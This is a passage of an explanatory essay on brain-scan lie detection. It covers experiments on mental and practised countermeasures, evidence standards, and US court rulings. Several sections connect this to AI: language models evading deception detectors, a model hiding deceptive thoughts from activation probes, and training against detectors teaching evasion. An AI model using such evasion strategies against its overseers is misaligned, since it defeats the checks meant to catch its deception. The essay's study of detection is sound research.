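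Planning a movement activates brain regions that control movement, so an examiner might notice this countermeasure. Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues therefore tested a purely mental one in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019). Twenty students viewed the numbers 3 to 8 in a scanner. At first, none of the numbers was secret. The researchers then gave each student a secret number to hide. Finally, the students hid it while trying to make it less meaningful to themselves and the other numbers more meaningful.

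In seven brain regions that respond to hidden knowledge, the average response to the secret number fell from 3.22 to 2.06 units. The response to the other numbers rose only from 0.71 to 0.89, a change that could be due to chance. The test depends on the gap between the two, which shrank by more than half. Unlike the polygraph countermeasures, this one seems to have worked mainly by weakening the response to the secret number.

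Hsu and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish scans of students with a secret number from scans of students without one, using no examples of the countermeasure. They tested the classifiers on students left out of training. In this table, sensitivity is the share of students with a secret number that the classifier flagged when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 20% of those without one.

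| Data used | AUC, no countermeasure | AUC, countermeasure | Sensitivity, no countermeasure | Sensitivity, countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity in seven regions | 84% | 71% | 80% | 61% |
| Separate voxels in those regions | 84% | 68% | 75% | 37% |
| Voxels across the whole brain | 79% | 73% | 65% | 42% |

The fall in AUC for the whole-brain classifier could be due to chance, and the researchers suggest that whole-brain methods may be harder to defeat. But 20 people are too few to establish that, and the classifier still missed many more students when they used the countermeasure.

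Another of their tests provides better evidence for whole-brain methods. When the researchers trained a whole-brain classifier on students who were using the countermeasure, its AUC was 79%, almost the same as without the countermeasure, while the equivalent classifiers for the seven regions reached only 63%. The countermeasure had therefore not erased the difference from the scans, but the classifier had to be trained on examples of the countermeasure, so an examiner would have to know in advance which one to expect.

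People can also use attention to defeat a test of whether they recognise a face. In a 2015 experiment that Hsu and colleagues describe, volunteers concentrated on superficial features of familiar faces and recalled people they knew in real life when they saw new faces. This reduced a classifier's accuracy from well above chance to chance.

### Tests designed to resist countermeasures

Designers of EEG tests have tried to make countermeasures harder to use. In the ordinary P300 test, the suspect must take in each item and choose a button at the same time. Peter Rosenfeld's group at Northwestern University separated these tasks in the complex trial protocol. The suspect first sees an item that requires no decision, such as a possible murder weapon, and a second or two later sees a string of digits that requires one. The group meant this to strengthen the automatic response to the item and leave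 less opportunity to interfere with it.

Rissman and Murphy report that in the group's own studies, sensitivity and specificity stayed above 90% when people used countermeasures. People using countermeasures also pressed the buttons more slowly, which made them detectable. A refined countermeasure removed this delay, but the P300 still identified more than 80% of the guilty people trained to use it. The only independent group that Rissman and Murphy knew of largely reproduced the main findings but found some vulnerability to countermeasures.

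People may also try to suppress the memory itself, which reduced the P300 for remembered events in some experiments. But when researchers made the complex trial protocol slightly easier, people who tried to suppress their memories did not differ significantly from guilty people who did not try, so the difficulty of the task may have caused the earlier reductions. Trying to suppress the response to very familiar information, such as one's own name, either had no effect or made the response stronger.

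Another approach is to show the items too quickly for people to react deliberately. Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, showed volunteers streams of 15 first names at ten per second. At that speed people consciously notice few of the names, but their own usually stands out and produces a P300. The volunteers adopted a false name and denied seeing their real one.

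The test identified all 12 people who used no countermeasure and 27 of the 30 who used one of three countermeasures. Ten people tried hard not to see their own name, and the test missed two of them. Another ten tried to count two unfamiliar names that appeared often, and the test missed one person. The last ten tried to find one of those unfamiliar names and pretend it was theirs, and the test identified all ten. The AUC was 99.8% without countermeasures and between 95% and 99.4% with them.

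Bowman and colleagues argue that people cannot stop a meaningful name from reaching their awareness, or quickly pick out a meaningless one just because it appears often. But few things are as meaningful to people as their own name. A burglar might not notice the name of a street or a stolen object shown at the same speed, so the result may not apply to details of a crime. Also, only eight people took part as innocents, too few for a good estimate of the false alarm rate.

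In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), 60 volunteers stole a ring, then looked at the names of the ring and other items while denying that they recognised the ring. After each answer, they saw the "lie detector's" verdict on whether it was true. The verdicts on the ring and on the unfamiliar items were actually random, but someone hiding a theft should care more about the verdict on the ring. The researchers measured the P300 after these verdicts as well as after the items.

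Half of the thieves used a mental countermeasure to make some of the other items more meaningful. Another 30 people had stolen nothing. The table shows how well each measurement distinguished the thieves from the innocent group.

| Measurement | AUC, no countermeasure | AUC, countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| P300 after the item | 82% | 69% |
| P300 after the verdict | 80% | 86% |
| Both combined | 87% | 82% |

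The countermeasure made the ordinary measurement less accurate, but not the new one. The new measurement's accuracy appeared to improve, though this could be due to chance. Earlier work also found that verdicts about the hidden item produced no special response in people who did not intend to hide it. This could help with innocent people who know details of a crime, if they admit what they know.

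However, the thieves had learned a countermeasure meant to hide that they recognized the ring. They had not learned to change how they reacted to the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other countermeasures need testing. A suspect who knew that the verdicts were random might also stop caring about them.

### Changing what one knows or believes

A person using any of these countermeasures still knows the truth. In a 2023 discussion of lie detectors for language models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described other responses people have to lie detectors and to punishment for lying. They avoid finding out the truth, come to believe the falsehood, stop regarding what they say as a lie, or practise until they can lie convincingly. He thought AI systems might respond in similar ways.

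These strategies should affect some detectors more than others. The table gives predictions based on what each detector measures, not experimental results.

| Strategy | Detector of fear or mental effort | Test for hidden knowledge | Belief detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid learning the truth | Nothing to detect | Nothing to detect | Nothing to detect |
| Come to believe the falsehood | Weaker signal | May still detect recognition | Weaker signal, or none |
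| Stop regarding it as a lie | Weaker signal | Little change | Little change |
| Practise the lie | Weaker signal | Little change | Little change |

Avoiding knowledge is the most reliable strategy because it leaves nothing for a detector to find. A director who tells staff not to report how they met a sales target can truthfully deny knowing that they committed fraud. The director may still suspect it, but a suspicion is much less specific than knowledge and harder to ask about. If organisations began testing managers, more managers might avoid learning about wrongdoing.

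Some people come to believe what it suits them to say. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions that assign people to one side of a question at random. Debaters became more likely to believe factual claims that favoured their side, and more confident that their side was right. The shift remained when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers, which suggests that the debaters had really changed their minds.

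But the debaters argued about contested questions, where they could focus on the evidence that suited them. It is much harder to persuade yourself that you didn't take a ring out of a drawer an hour ago. So self-deception seems to be a bigger problem for questions about motives, blame and what someone really knew than for those about a recent physical act.

The third strategy depends on how people think about what they are saying. A new employee who says they are excited to start may regard it as politeness, not a claim about their feelings. Mowshowitz also gives the example of a poker player who denies bluffing because the mathematics supported the bet. Someone who thinks this way may feel no guilt and make little effort to hide anything, but thinking this way doesn't change their beliefs, so a good belief detector could still find that the new employee isn't excited.

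Practice helps people tell lies they can prepare, as the early fMRI experiment on memorised lies suggested. In *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* (2012), Hu, Chen and Fu measured how long 48 people took to answer questions truthfully and falsely. False answers normally take longer, but this difference disappeared in people who had trained to give them faster. Practice makes a lie easier to tell without making the person believe it, so it would help more against a detector of mental effort than against a detector of belief. It would help less if the examiner asked an unexpected question.

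One reply to Mowshowitz was that even people who deceive themselves usually keep track of the truth somewhere, because they need it to predict what will happen. It alludes to a story about a man who says he has an invisible dragon in his garage. When a visitor suggests throwing flour into the air to reveal its outline, he immediately answers that flour passes through it. He seems to believe in the dragon, but to have an excuse ready for each test that would fail, part of his mind must expect the garage to be empty.

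If this is right, a sufficiently precise detector could look for what a person expects instead of what they say or feel. The reply acknowledges that present methods of detecting lies in people are far too crude for this. The argument is also weaker for beliefs that nothing will test. The dragon's owner has to anticipate the flour test, but a man who has convinced himself that he meant well 20 years ago may never need to predict anything that depends on his real motives. The argument also doesn't apply to the director who avoided learning about the fraud, because a person can't keep track of a fact they never learned.

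### Learning from feedback

People who want to hide something from a brain scanner have to change activity that they cannot feel. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, has used a similar point to argue that even a very deceptive model might be easy to catch. A model normally gets no feedback on how its activations represent its thoughts, so it has no obvious way to learn to disguise them. Nanda says that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their instruments would miss.

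Nanda also describes the opposite intuition, that a person who expects a scan might learn not to have deceptive thoughts during it. The countermeasure experiments suggest that this is sometimes possible. The students in Hsu's experiment did not see their brain activity, but their instructions were based on how the test worked. People may therefore be able to defeat a detector without feedback if they know what it measures. Nanda's aliens would have an advantage because nobody on Earth understood their instruments.

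Feedback can help even when a person doesn't understand the detector. In neurofeedback, researchers measure someone's brain activity and show them the result almost immediately, so that they can learn to change it by trial and error. In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, Shibata and colleagues (2011) asked volunteers to make a green disc as large as possible by somehow changing their brain activity. The disc grew when activity in the visual areas of the brain resembled the pattern produced by seeing stripes at a particular angle.

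Over several days, the volunteers learned to produce the pattern without seeing any stripes, using only a pattern classifier's score as feedback. They also became better at recognising stripes at that angle, although they did not know what the disc measured.

Shibata's experiment seriously challenges the idea that people cannot hide their thoughts from an unfamiliar machine. But the volunteers had to produce only one pattern, in a well-understood area of the brain, and they had nothing to hide. Someone trying to beat a lie detector would have to suppress the signal of a lie while listening to questions and answering them, and might have to do so for many different questions. The experiment does not show that people can learn to do this. In 2003 the National Research Council had already named biofeedback, in which people learn to control bodily responses such as heart rate, as a possible but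 unexplored countermeasure.

An experiment with eye movements came closer to letting people practise against a real detector. In *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces to countermeasures*, Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues (2023) asked people to memorise four faces at a time, sometimes including a celebrity. People tend to look at a familiar face first and then avoid it while they study the others. One group of 15 people saw a graph of their own eye movements halfway through and tried to look at all the faces equally. The researchers expected this feedback to help people change their eye movements, but they concluded that the test was resistant to the countermeasures. The volunteers saw only one graph, so the experiment does not show what longer practice would achieve.

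Unlimited access to a detector would let someone try many strategies and keep the ones that work. Suppose one strategy in ten defeats a particular detector for a particular person. Someone who chooses a strategy blindly has a 10% chance of success. Someone who can try 20 of them on a copy of the detector has a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88%, of finding at least one that works, if the attempts are independent. With a noisy detector, they would have to repeat each attempt to check that they had not passed by luck, but they could take as long as they liked.

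Similarly, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) warns that training an AI model against a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of being honest.

How easily people could practise depends on the equipment. A text classifier would be the easiest to practise against, because a person with a copy could revise a written statement before submitting it. EEG equipment is much cheaper than an fMRI scanner, so a criminal group or a small intelligence service could more easily build its own version of an EEG test. The cost of an fMRI scanner would keep most individuals from practising, but not a government that wanted to prepare its spies. A detector's owner could make practice harder by keeping its design and scores secret, but this would also hinder independent researchers looking for its weaknesses.

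## What evidence would show that a brain-based lie detector works?

A lie detector based on brain scans would have to meet all six conditions in this table before we could say it works. For each condition, the table also gives one of the closest fMRI results so far.

| Condition | One of the closest results so far |
|---|---|
| Its signal occurs whenever people lie, and not otherwise | Lee and colleagues' corrected classifier told lies from merely selfish choices with an AUC of 53.3% |
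| It can judge a single answer | Langleben and colleagues' classifier was right about 76.5% of single answers from four new people, but every lie was a "no" and every truth a "yes" |
| It works on people, topics and kinds of lie absent from its training | Kozel's ring-or-watch test was right about 86% of people in a second city, but only 71% after small changes to the procedure |
| It works when the stakes are real | Volunteers have chosen to lie for small sums of money, without risking punishment |
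| It resists people trained to beat it | Hsu and colleagues' whole-brain test for hidden knowledge kept an AUC of 79%, but only after training on the countermeasure |
| Its errors are rare enough for its intended use | Kozel's staged-sabotage test caught every guilty person but wrongly flagged 67% of the innocent ones |

### Detecting lies and nothing else

*fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) gives reasons to doubt that the usual brain signals are specific to lying. In one experiment it describes, three people each picked a number and later watched a series of numbers in a scanner. When their own number appeared, all three showed more activity in frontal and parietal regions linked to lying, even though they were only looking. A lie may also fail to produce the signal, because telling a painful truth may take more effort than telling a well-rehearsed lie.

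Researchers disagree about whether they need to solve this problem before testing a detector in realistic conditions. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, argue that they don't. Doctors prescribe antidepressants without knowing exactly how the drugs work, and a scan could likewise be useful if it reliably separated lies from truths in one fixed style of questioning. Farah and colleagues would deal with the confounds first and pay for large real-world trials only if the method still worked.

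The second approach seems safer because a suspect may well try to defeat a scan, whereas patients don't usually try to make their antidepressants fail. A detector that responds to memorable objects rather than to lies could also build up a good record, then fail on an innocent person who remembers the object.

A detector also has to work on single answers. If a witness tells one lie among 20 truthful answers, a scan averaged over all of them will mostly reflect the truthful ones. Farah and colleagues knew of only two studies that reported accuracy on single answers, and both used the same scans of people lying about playing cards.

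### New lies and real stakes

The replication of Kozel's test used new people but kept the same staged theft. A harder test would be to train a detector on denials of theft and then try it on answers about something else, such as an affair or a tax return. Yoo and Skapars ran the equivalent test on language models, and their original probe's AUC fell to 61% on the least familiar kind of deception.

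The stakes of a lie may change the brain signal that a detector measures. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, a 2026 EEG study, neither rewarded nor punished lies. The researchers note that an earlier study, which rewarded successful lies, found the opposite pattern in one brain response. One possible reason is that the reward made a lie feel like the correct answer. A classifier that relied on this response might therefore mistake lies for truths when lies are rewarded.

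Real suspects also have much more to fear than volunteers. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume by Bizzi and colleagues, expects a serious accusation to cause extreme anxiety in innocent and guilty people alike. She also thinks people could probably activate the regions linked to lying by repeatedly subtracting seven in their heads. A convincing test would include people who know how the detector works, have practised on it and earn money if they beat it.

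The acceptable error rate depends on how the detector is used. Langleben and Moriarty doubt that any lie detector will become accurate enough to screen large groups of mostly innocent people, because of the base-rate problem. They think fMRI might be useful in criminal investigations, where a larger share of the people tested are lying.

### Finding out who lied

Researchers cannot measure a lie detector's error rates without knowing which statements are lies. The easiest way to know is to tell volunteers when to lie. Schnuerch and colleagues defend this method because it isolates the mental steps involved in lying, although they accept that it leaves out people's motives and emotions. Kanwisher objects that a false answer given on request is an "instructed falsehood", not a lie, because the person is just following instructions.

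Kanwisher thinks a realistic test would need people accused of serious crimes, some guilty and some innocent. They would have to cooperate and believe that the scan could affect their case, and the researchers would eventually have to learn who had lied. She asks whether anyone could ever conduct such a study ethically.

*Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* rejects trial verdicts as an objective record of who lied. Juries make mistakes, and if a jury has heard the result of a scan, its verdict is not an independent check on that scan. Confessions can also depend on the test result, as they often do in polygraph research.

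Investigators sometimes learn later whether someone lied. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union and Russia for years, twice passed a polygraph, and his exposure gave investigators a reason to reconsider those results. But if a spy passed and was never caught, their records would still list the spy as a truthful person whom the test had correctly cleared.

Physical evidence is more useful for establishing what people did than what they believed. A video may show that a man signed a false invoice, but not that he knew it was false.

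### The same problem in language models

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector for language models. Ground truth might seem easier to obtain for models because researchers can control what a model is told and read its activations. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

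Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

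In other cases, the model may be playing a role. In one test, a model is told that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether they are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The test's scoring rules would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked it who would write instructions like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A volunteer is in a similar position when lying to an experimenter who already knows the truth.

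Instructions can also change what a model represents as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it usually still said it was Qwen after they told it to stop role-playing. If the instruction changed its belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Ground truth is in one respect easier to establish for people than for AI, because people's beliefs are more stable and we can often infer them from their actions if we know what they want. A man who says a safe is empty, then returns at night to break into it, probably didn't believe what he said. Smith and colleagues consider actions that contradict a stated belief the most convincing evidence of an intention to deceive. A chatbot that only talks provides no such evidence, and researchers don't agree on what, if anything, it wants.

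### What lies must have in common

Detection may not be possible even with perfect labels. According to Smith and colleagues, a detector will work on new kinds of deception only if something about the system stays consistent across cases. In the easiest case, some internal feature would be active during every lie, whether or not it caused the lie. A feature that distinguished true statements from false ones, regardless of who made them, would also help.

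The opposite extreme is a program that only looks up stored answers in an enormous table. Some of its answers might be deceptive, but the program would retrieve them exactly as it retrieves honest ones, so a probe would have no difference in processing to detect.

To take a more realistic example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. Yet it may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. An opponent could learn to expect the tactic by watching the program play, but might find no common signal for it inside the program.

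Human lies could be like this. Hiding a playing card may have too little in common with denying an affair for one detector to catch both. No brain region was active in nearly all the fMRI studies of lying, which fits this possibility. But Farah and colleagues think the variation may partly reflect differences in tasks, scanning and statistical methods. If lies vary this much, researchers might still build a detector for one kind, such as denials of a recent theft, but they could not assume that it worked on any other.

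### Remedies that could work with people

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around the labelling problem, though they think none is sufficient alone. One is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. The human equivalent is the belief detector described earlier. Researchers could test such a detector by staging an event, so that they know what a volunteer saw. But when they train a false fact into a model, they still have to check whether the model believes it.

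Researchers can also test a detector on cases in which a model writes down its plan to deceive. With people, they might use private messages or diaries. Both samples would be biased toward liars who put their plans into words, so a detector that caught them might miss liars who didn't.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes another approach, comparing a model's behaviour when it has more or less incentive to deceive. Researchers can do this with people by changing how much a false report pays. But as in Greene and Paxton's coin-toss experiment, they would not be able to tell which reports were lies, so the method cannot provide labels for single answers.

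A competitive game may be the most useful remedy because it needs no labels. Smith and colleagues suggest having equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards successful lies. Without a detector, each should win half the time. If one player gets a detector and starts winning more often, the detector is probably providing useful information.

In a human version, one player could play cards from inside a scanner while the opponent saw the detector's verdicts. If the verdicts raised the opponent's share of wins from 50% to 60%, a study of about 200 independent games would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

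The detector might still help by picking up something other than lies. In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves and must hide it, so a detector that identified them would do well without recognising lies. A brain scan might likewise pick up disappointment at a bad hand of cards. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing detectors on variations of a game and on related games.

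Games also allow double bluffs. *Artificial neural network models*, a study of lying in an interactive setting, points out that when both sides expect deception, a player can mislead an opponent by telling the truth. The rules of a game may therefore identify the false statements but not all the deceptive ones, which is a good reason to count wins instead.

### How many people to test

Researchers need a large sample to show that false alarms are rare. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that a detector wrongly accuses fewer than 1% of truthful people. If the true rate were exactly 1%, each truthful person would have a 99% chance of passing. The chance that *n* people would all pass is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299:

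0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

The researchers would therefore have to test about 300 truthful people without a false alarm. They would need 473 people if they planned to allow one false alarm, and 628 if they planned to allow two.

Even a good detector could easily fail this test. If its real false alarm rate were 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, it would have only a 22% chance of testing 299 truthful people without an error. The earlier screening example, with 10 liars among 10,000 people, required a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. To demonstrate that rate, researchers would need to test about 3,000 truthful people without a false alarm.

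These calculations apply only to the kind of people in the sample. Farah and colleagues warn that age, schizophrenia, post-traumatic stress disorder and high anxiety are associated with differences in brain scans. Langleben and Moriarty report that the main regions linked to lying do not seem to depend on gender, handedness or language. But they are describing group averages, which could be similar even if the detector made more mistakes in one group than in another.

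Suppose a regulator wanted evidence for four age groups, five medical categories and six languages. An evenly spread sample of 1,794 truthful people would include 299 speakers of each language and more than 299 people in every age group and medical category. But it would not show whether the detector worked on, say, elderly Spanish speakers with depression. To test 299 people in each of the 120 combinations, researchers would need 35,880 in total.

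A statistical model could reduce this number by pooling results from similar groups. However, researchers would have to assume that the detector works similarly in those groups, which is partly what they want to find out.

### The proposed trials

Langleben and Moriarty proposed measuring error rates in a series of studies modelled on clinical trials, each with perhaps 30 to 100 people. Some would vary the participants' age or another characteristic while keeping the lying task the same, and others would vary the task for one type of participant. The studies would also test countermeasures and higher stakes, and compare fMRI with the polygraph. Together they would involve hundreds of people at several research centres and cost millions of dollars, though far less than an average late-stage drug trial.

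Trials of this size would be a big improvement, but each could rule out only fairly high error rates. If 100 truthful people all passed, the false alarm rate could still be almost 3%, at the same confidence level as before.

Langleben and Moriarty also wanted to mix a few liars with many truthful people, as in real screening. Testing so few liars would leave the detector's sensitivity very uncertain. If it caught all five liars in a trial, it might still miss up to 45% of liars in general. Researchers could get better estimates by testing many liars and many truthful people, then using Bayes' theorem to calculate the results for any base rate.

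The trials would need other safeguards. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* warns that suspects may react to a questioner's tone or expectations, so the questioners should not know who is lying. It also notes that research groups have developed different ways of analysing scans. Researchers should choose one method before a trial begins, so that they cannot try several and report whichever worked best.

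In 2012 Langleben and Moriarty described fMRI lie detection as stuck between the first and second of the three main phases of clinical trials. The companies selling it could not carry out the largest trials, and the US National Institutes of Health did not treat deception as a health issue. Congress had provided $5 million for a centre for deception detection at the University of South Carolina, but Langleben and Moriarty found no peer-reviewed papers on lie detection from the centre.

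It is unclear whether anyone has since carried out the full programme. The 2016 comparison of fMRI with the polygraph at the University of Pennsylvania, where Langleben worked, covered one part of it, but with only 28 people and no truthful group. That year, the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* reported that research had continued but the scientific consensus about its value had not changed. In 2026, Rustad and Brennen still considered fMRI unsuitable for lie detection.

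### Practical limits

Even a detector that passed these trials would not work on everyone. According to Kanwisher, movement of more than a few millimetres makes fMRI data useless, so researchers discard roughly one in five to ten volunteers, even though the volunteers try to keep still. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* cites a review of fMRI trials in which researchers excluded 38 of 192 people (20%) because of head movement or insufficient data. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 375 truthful people to get 299 usable scans.

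A suspect could deliberately spoil a scan by moving their tongue. The examiner would probably notice, but would then have to decide what to make of it. Treating a spoiled scan as a sign of guilt would penalise truthful people who cannot keep still, while ignoring it would give liars an easy way to avoid the test. A trial should at least report how many scans were unusable, because a detector that is 95% accurate on people whose scans were usable may be much less useful than it sounds.

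The scanner's powerful magnet can also rule out people with medical implants, metal pins or shrapnel. Some others cannot be scanned because they are claustrophobic, or because they have Parkinson's disease and cannot keep still without medication.

Cost is another obstacle, because a national justice system would have to buy, staff and maintain enough scanners. The 2013 review noted that no portable fMRI system was suitable for a courtroom, and predicted that when scanners or software improved, people convicted under the old system might ask for a new test.

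Near-infrared spectroscopy, which is portable, would avoid some of these problems. In *Single-trial lie detection using a combined fNIRS-polygraph system*, Bhutta, Hong and colleagues (2015) combined it with a polygraph to try to judge single answers. But *Artificial neural network models* describes the research on detecting deception with this method as limited. A portable detector would also need its own trials, because results from fMRI might not apply to it.

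## What would law and consent require, and who would gain from such a detector?

US judges have considered brain-scan lie detection in only a handful of cases, and they seem to have rejected it whenever the other side objected. Their reasons were mostly scientific, so better evidence might change future rulings. But some judges would not let juries hear results from even a perfect lie detector. Courts would also have to decide whether the police could scan a suspect who refused.

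### Frye and Daubert

Most US courts apply one of two standards to scientific evidence. Under the Frye standard, from a 1923 case about an early lie detector, scientists in the relevant field must generally accept the method. The Daubert standard, from a 1993 Supreme Court decision, makes general acceptance one factor among several. The judge also asks whether anyone has tested the method, whether the research was peer reviewed, how often the method is wrong, and whether there are standards for using it.

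Federal courts apply the Daubert standard through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 403, a judge can also exclude evidence if the risk of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value.

### United States v. Semrau

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing government health programmes for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. He said that the billing codes were confusing and that he had acted in good faith, so the case depended partly on what he had believed. To support his account, his lawyer arranged brain scans with Steven Laken, the head of Cephos.

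Judge Stranch (2012) describes the scans in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. The first covered the billing codes, and Laken judged Semrau "not deceptive". The second covered separate charges about billing for a medical test, and the result was "being deceptive". Semrau had complained of fatigue, so Laken shortened the questions and scanned him again about two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

Laken discounted the failed scan, reporting that such a result was "only accurate 6 percent of the time". In one study, the test had cleared only 6% of truthful people. Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that this figure was not the chance that someone who failed was lying. If the test flags every liar and 94% of truthful people, and half of those tested are lying, then by Bayes' theorem about 52% of the people it flags are lying. A failed scan would therefore barely change a court's estimate from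 the initial 50%.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) advised excluding the fMRI scans. The magistrate judge accepted that researchers had tested the method in laboratories and published the results. But nobody knew its error rate in real cases, there were no agreed standards for using it, and scientists had not generally accepted it. Two of Cephos's own scientific advisers had co-written a 2008 article saying fMRI was not ready for real-world lie detection.

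The appeals court agreed. Semrau was 63, while the volunteers in Laken's studies were 18 to 50. He answered questions about events several years earlier, with a prison sentence at stake. Stranch was also troubled by the third scan, because the same reasoning could justify testing anyone until they passed. If a test catches 90% of liars, a liar who takes it three times has a 27% chance of passing at least once, assuming the results are independent.

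The court also objected to the evidence under Rule 403. Semrau's lawyer had not told the prosecutors about the scans, so they could not suggest questions or observe, and the defence could have kept a bad result to itself. Laken conceded that the scans showed only whether Semrau was truthful overall, and that he might have lied on some of the most important questions. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on nearly all the others, and the court pointed out that he could have been truthful overall and still guilty of those three.

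Laken also conceded that a scan shows what someone believes during the test, not what they believed when the events happened. This would be true even of a perfect belief detector. Fraud depends on intent at the time of the billing, so if Semrau had knowingly overbilled but later persuaded himself that he had acted in good faith, he could have passed the test without lying.

The ruling leaves room for courts to admit brain scans in the future. The appeals court had to decide only whether the trial court had abused its discretion. The magistrate judge had written that courts might someday admit fMRI lie detection even without a measured real-world error rate, if testing, standards and scientific acceptance all improved. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision correct given what was known at the time.

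### State v. Smith

A month before the Semrau ruling, a Maryland judge rejected an MRI scan as evidence in a murder case. Gary Smith, a former soldier, was accused of shooting his roommate, Michael McQueen, in 2006. Smith said McQueen had killed himself. According to the ABA Journal's *Murder Defendant Claims MRI Scan Indicates He Didn't Kill; Judge Disallows Evidence*, the scan came from the company No Lie MRI.

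VICE's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials* reports that examiners first told Smith to lie about simple facts, such as his age, to see his brain activity when he lied. They then compared those scans with scans taken while he answered questions such as "Did you kill Mike McQueen?" Joel Huizenga, who ran the company, said the scans proved beyond doubt that Smith was innocent. But lying about one's age on request may have little in common with lying about a killing.

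Judge Eric Johnson heard three days of testimony before the trial and excluded the scan. "These are brilliant people, and they don't agree," he said of the experts (Laris, 2012, *Washington Post*). Maryland then used the Frye standard, under which this lack of agreement was enough to exclude the scan. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience reports that an experiment by Ganis and colleagues, in which people defeated an fMRI test with tiny hidden movements, featured prominently in the case.

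Frank Haist, a neuroscientist who testified for Smith, told VICE that the exclusion seemed rather arbitrary. The court had let experts for both sides draw opposite conclusions from blood-pattern analysis, which Haist considered less reliable than fMRI. But this could equally be a reason to exclude the blood evidence.

Appeals courts overturned both of Smith's convictions. Before a planned third trial, his lawyer asked for a new hearing on the scan, but the court refused. Smith then took an Alford plea, in which a defendant maintains innocence but accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict, according to PBS's *Could brain scans determine guilt or innocence in court*.

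Maryland has since replaced Frye with Daubert, as *Appellate Review of Daubert Rulings* (2025) explains. Disagreement among scientists would no longer be enough to exclude a scan, but the unknown error rate would still count against it, as it did in Semrau's case.

### Should juries hear from a lie detector at all?

In 2010 a New York judge excluded a Cephos scan from an employment case, *Wilson v. Corestaff*, because it is the jury's job to decide whether a witness is credible. A more accurate scan would not remove that objection. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, four US Supreme Court justices have taken the view that, for the same reason, courts should exclude even a perfectly effective lie detector.

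In the Semrau ruling, Stranch quoted the Supreme Court's comparison between lie detection and DNA evidence. A DNA expert tells jurors something they could not find out for themselves, while a polygraph examiner offers another opinion on whether a witness is telling the truth, which the jurors are already there to decide.

The Carnegie Council's *Brain Scan Lie Detection* (2010) summarises the opposite view, held by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. He argues that if a court excludes weak science, jurors rely more heavily on evidence that may be even weaker, such as their own impression of a witness. People judging whether a stranger is lying are right only about 54% of the time, so a scan would not have to be very accurate to improve on that.

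But jurors would need to know how much weight to give the scan, which is difficult if nobody knows its error rate. They might also trust it too much. In one experiment that the Carnegie Council describes, people found made-up neuroscience reports more convincing when they came with pictures of the brain. Kraft and Giordano (2017) point out in *Integrating Brain Science and Law* that later researchers have questioned whether brain evidence has this effect on juries.

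### The companies that sold brain scans

No Lie MRI offered "truth-verification" sessions for $5,000, while a polygraph test could cost as little as $400, according to IEEE Spectrum's *MRI Lie Detectors*. The company claimed 90% accuracy and promised 99% "once product development is complete". It suggested using its scans to screen employees and for "risk reduction in dating", the Carnegie Council reports.

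Cephos focused more on legal disputes. It tested Semrau for free, though Laken acknowledged that he and the company could profit if courts began admitting the scans.

Huizenga later ran a company called Truthful Brain and told PBS that he hoped to get a scan admitted in another case. He also wanted a government to pay for a study of 1,000 people. Neither No Lie MRI nor Cephos seems to have persuaded a US judge to let a jury hear scan results over the other side's objection, and it is unclear when the two companies stopped offering scans.

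### Can the police force someone into a scanner?

Semrau and Smith both wanted their scans. A suspect who refused one in the US could invoke the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed the police to use a blood sample taken from a suspected drunk driver against his will, because a blood sample is not testimony.

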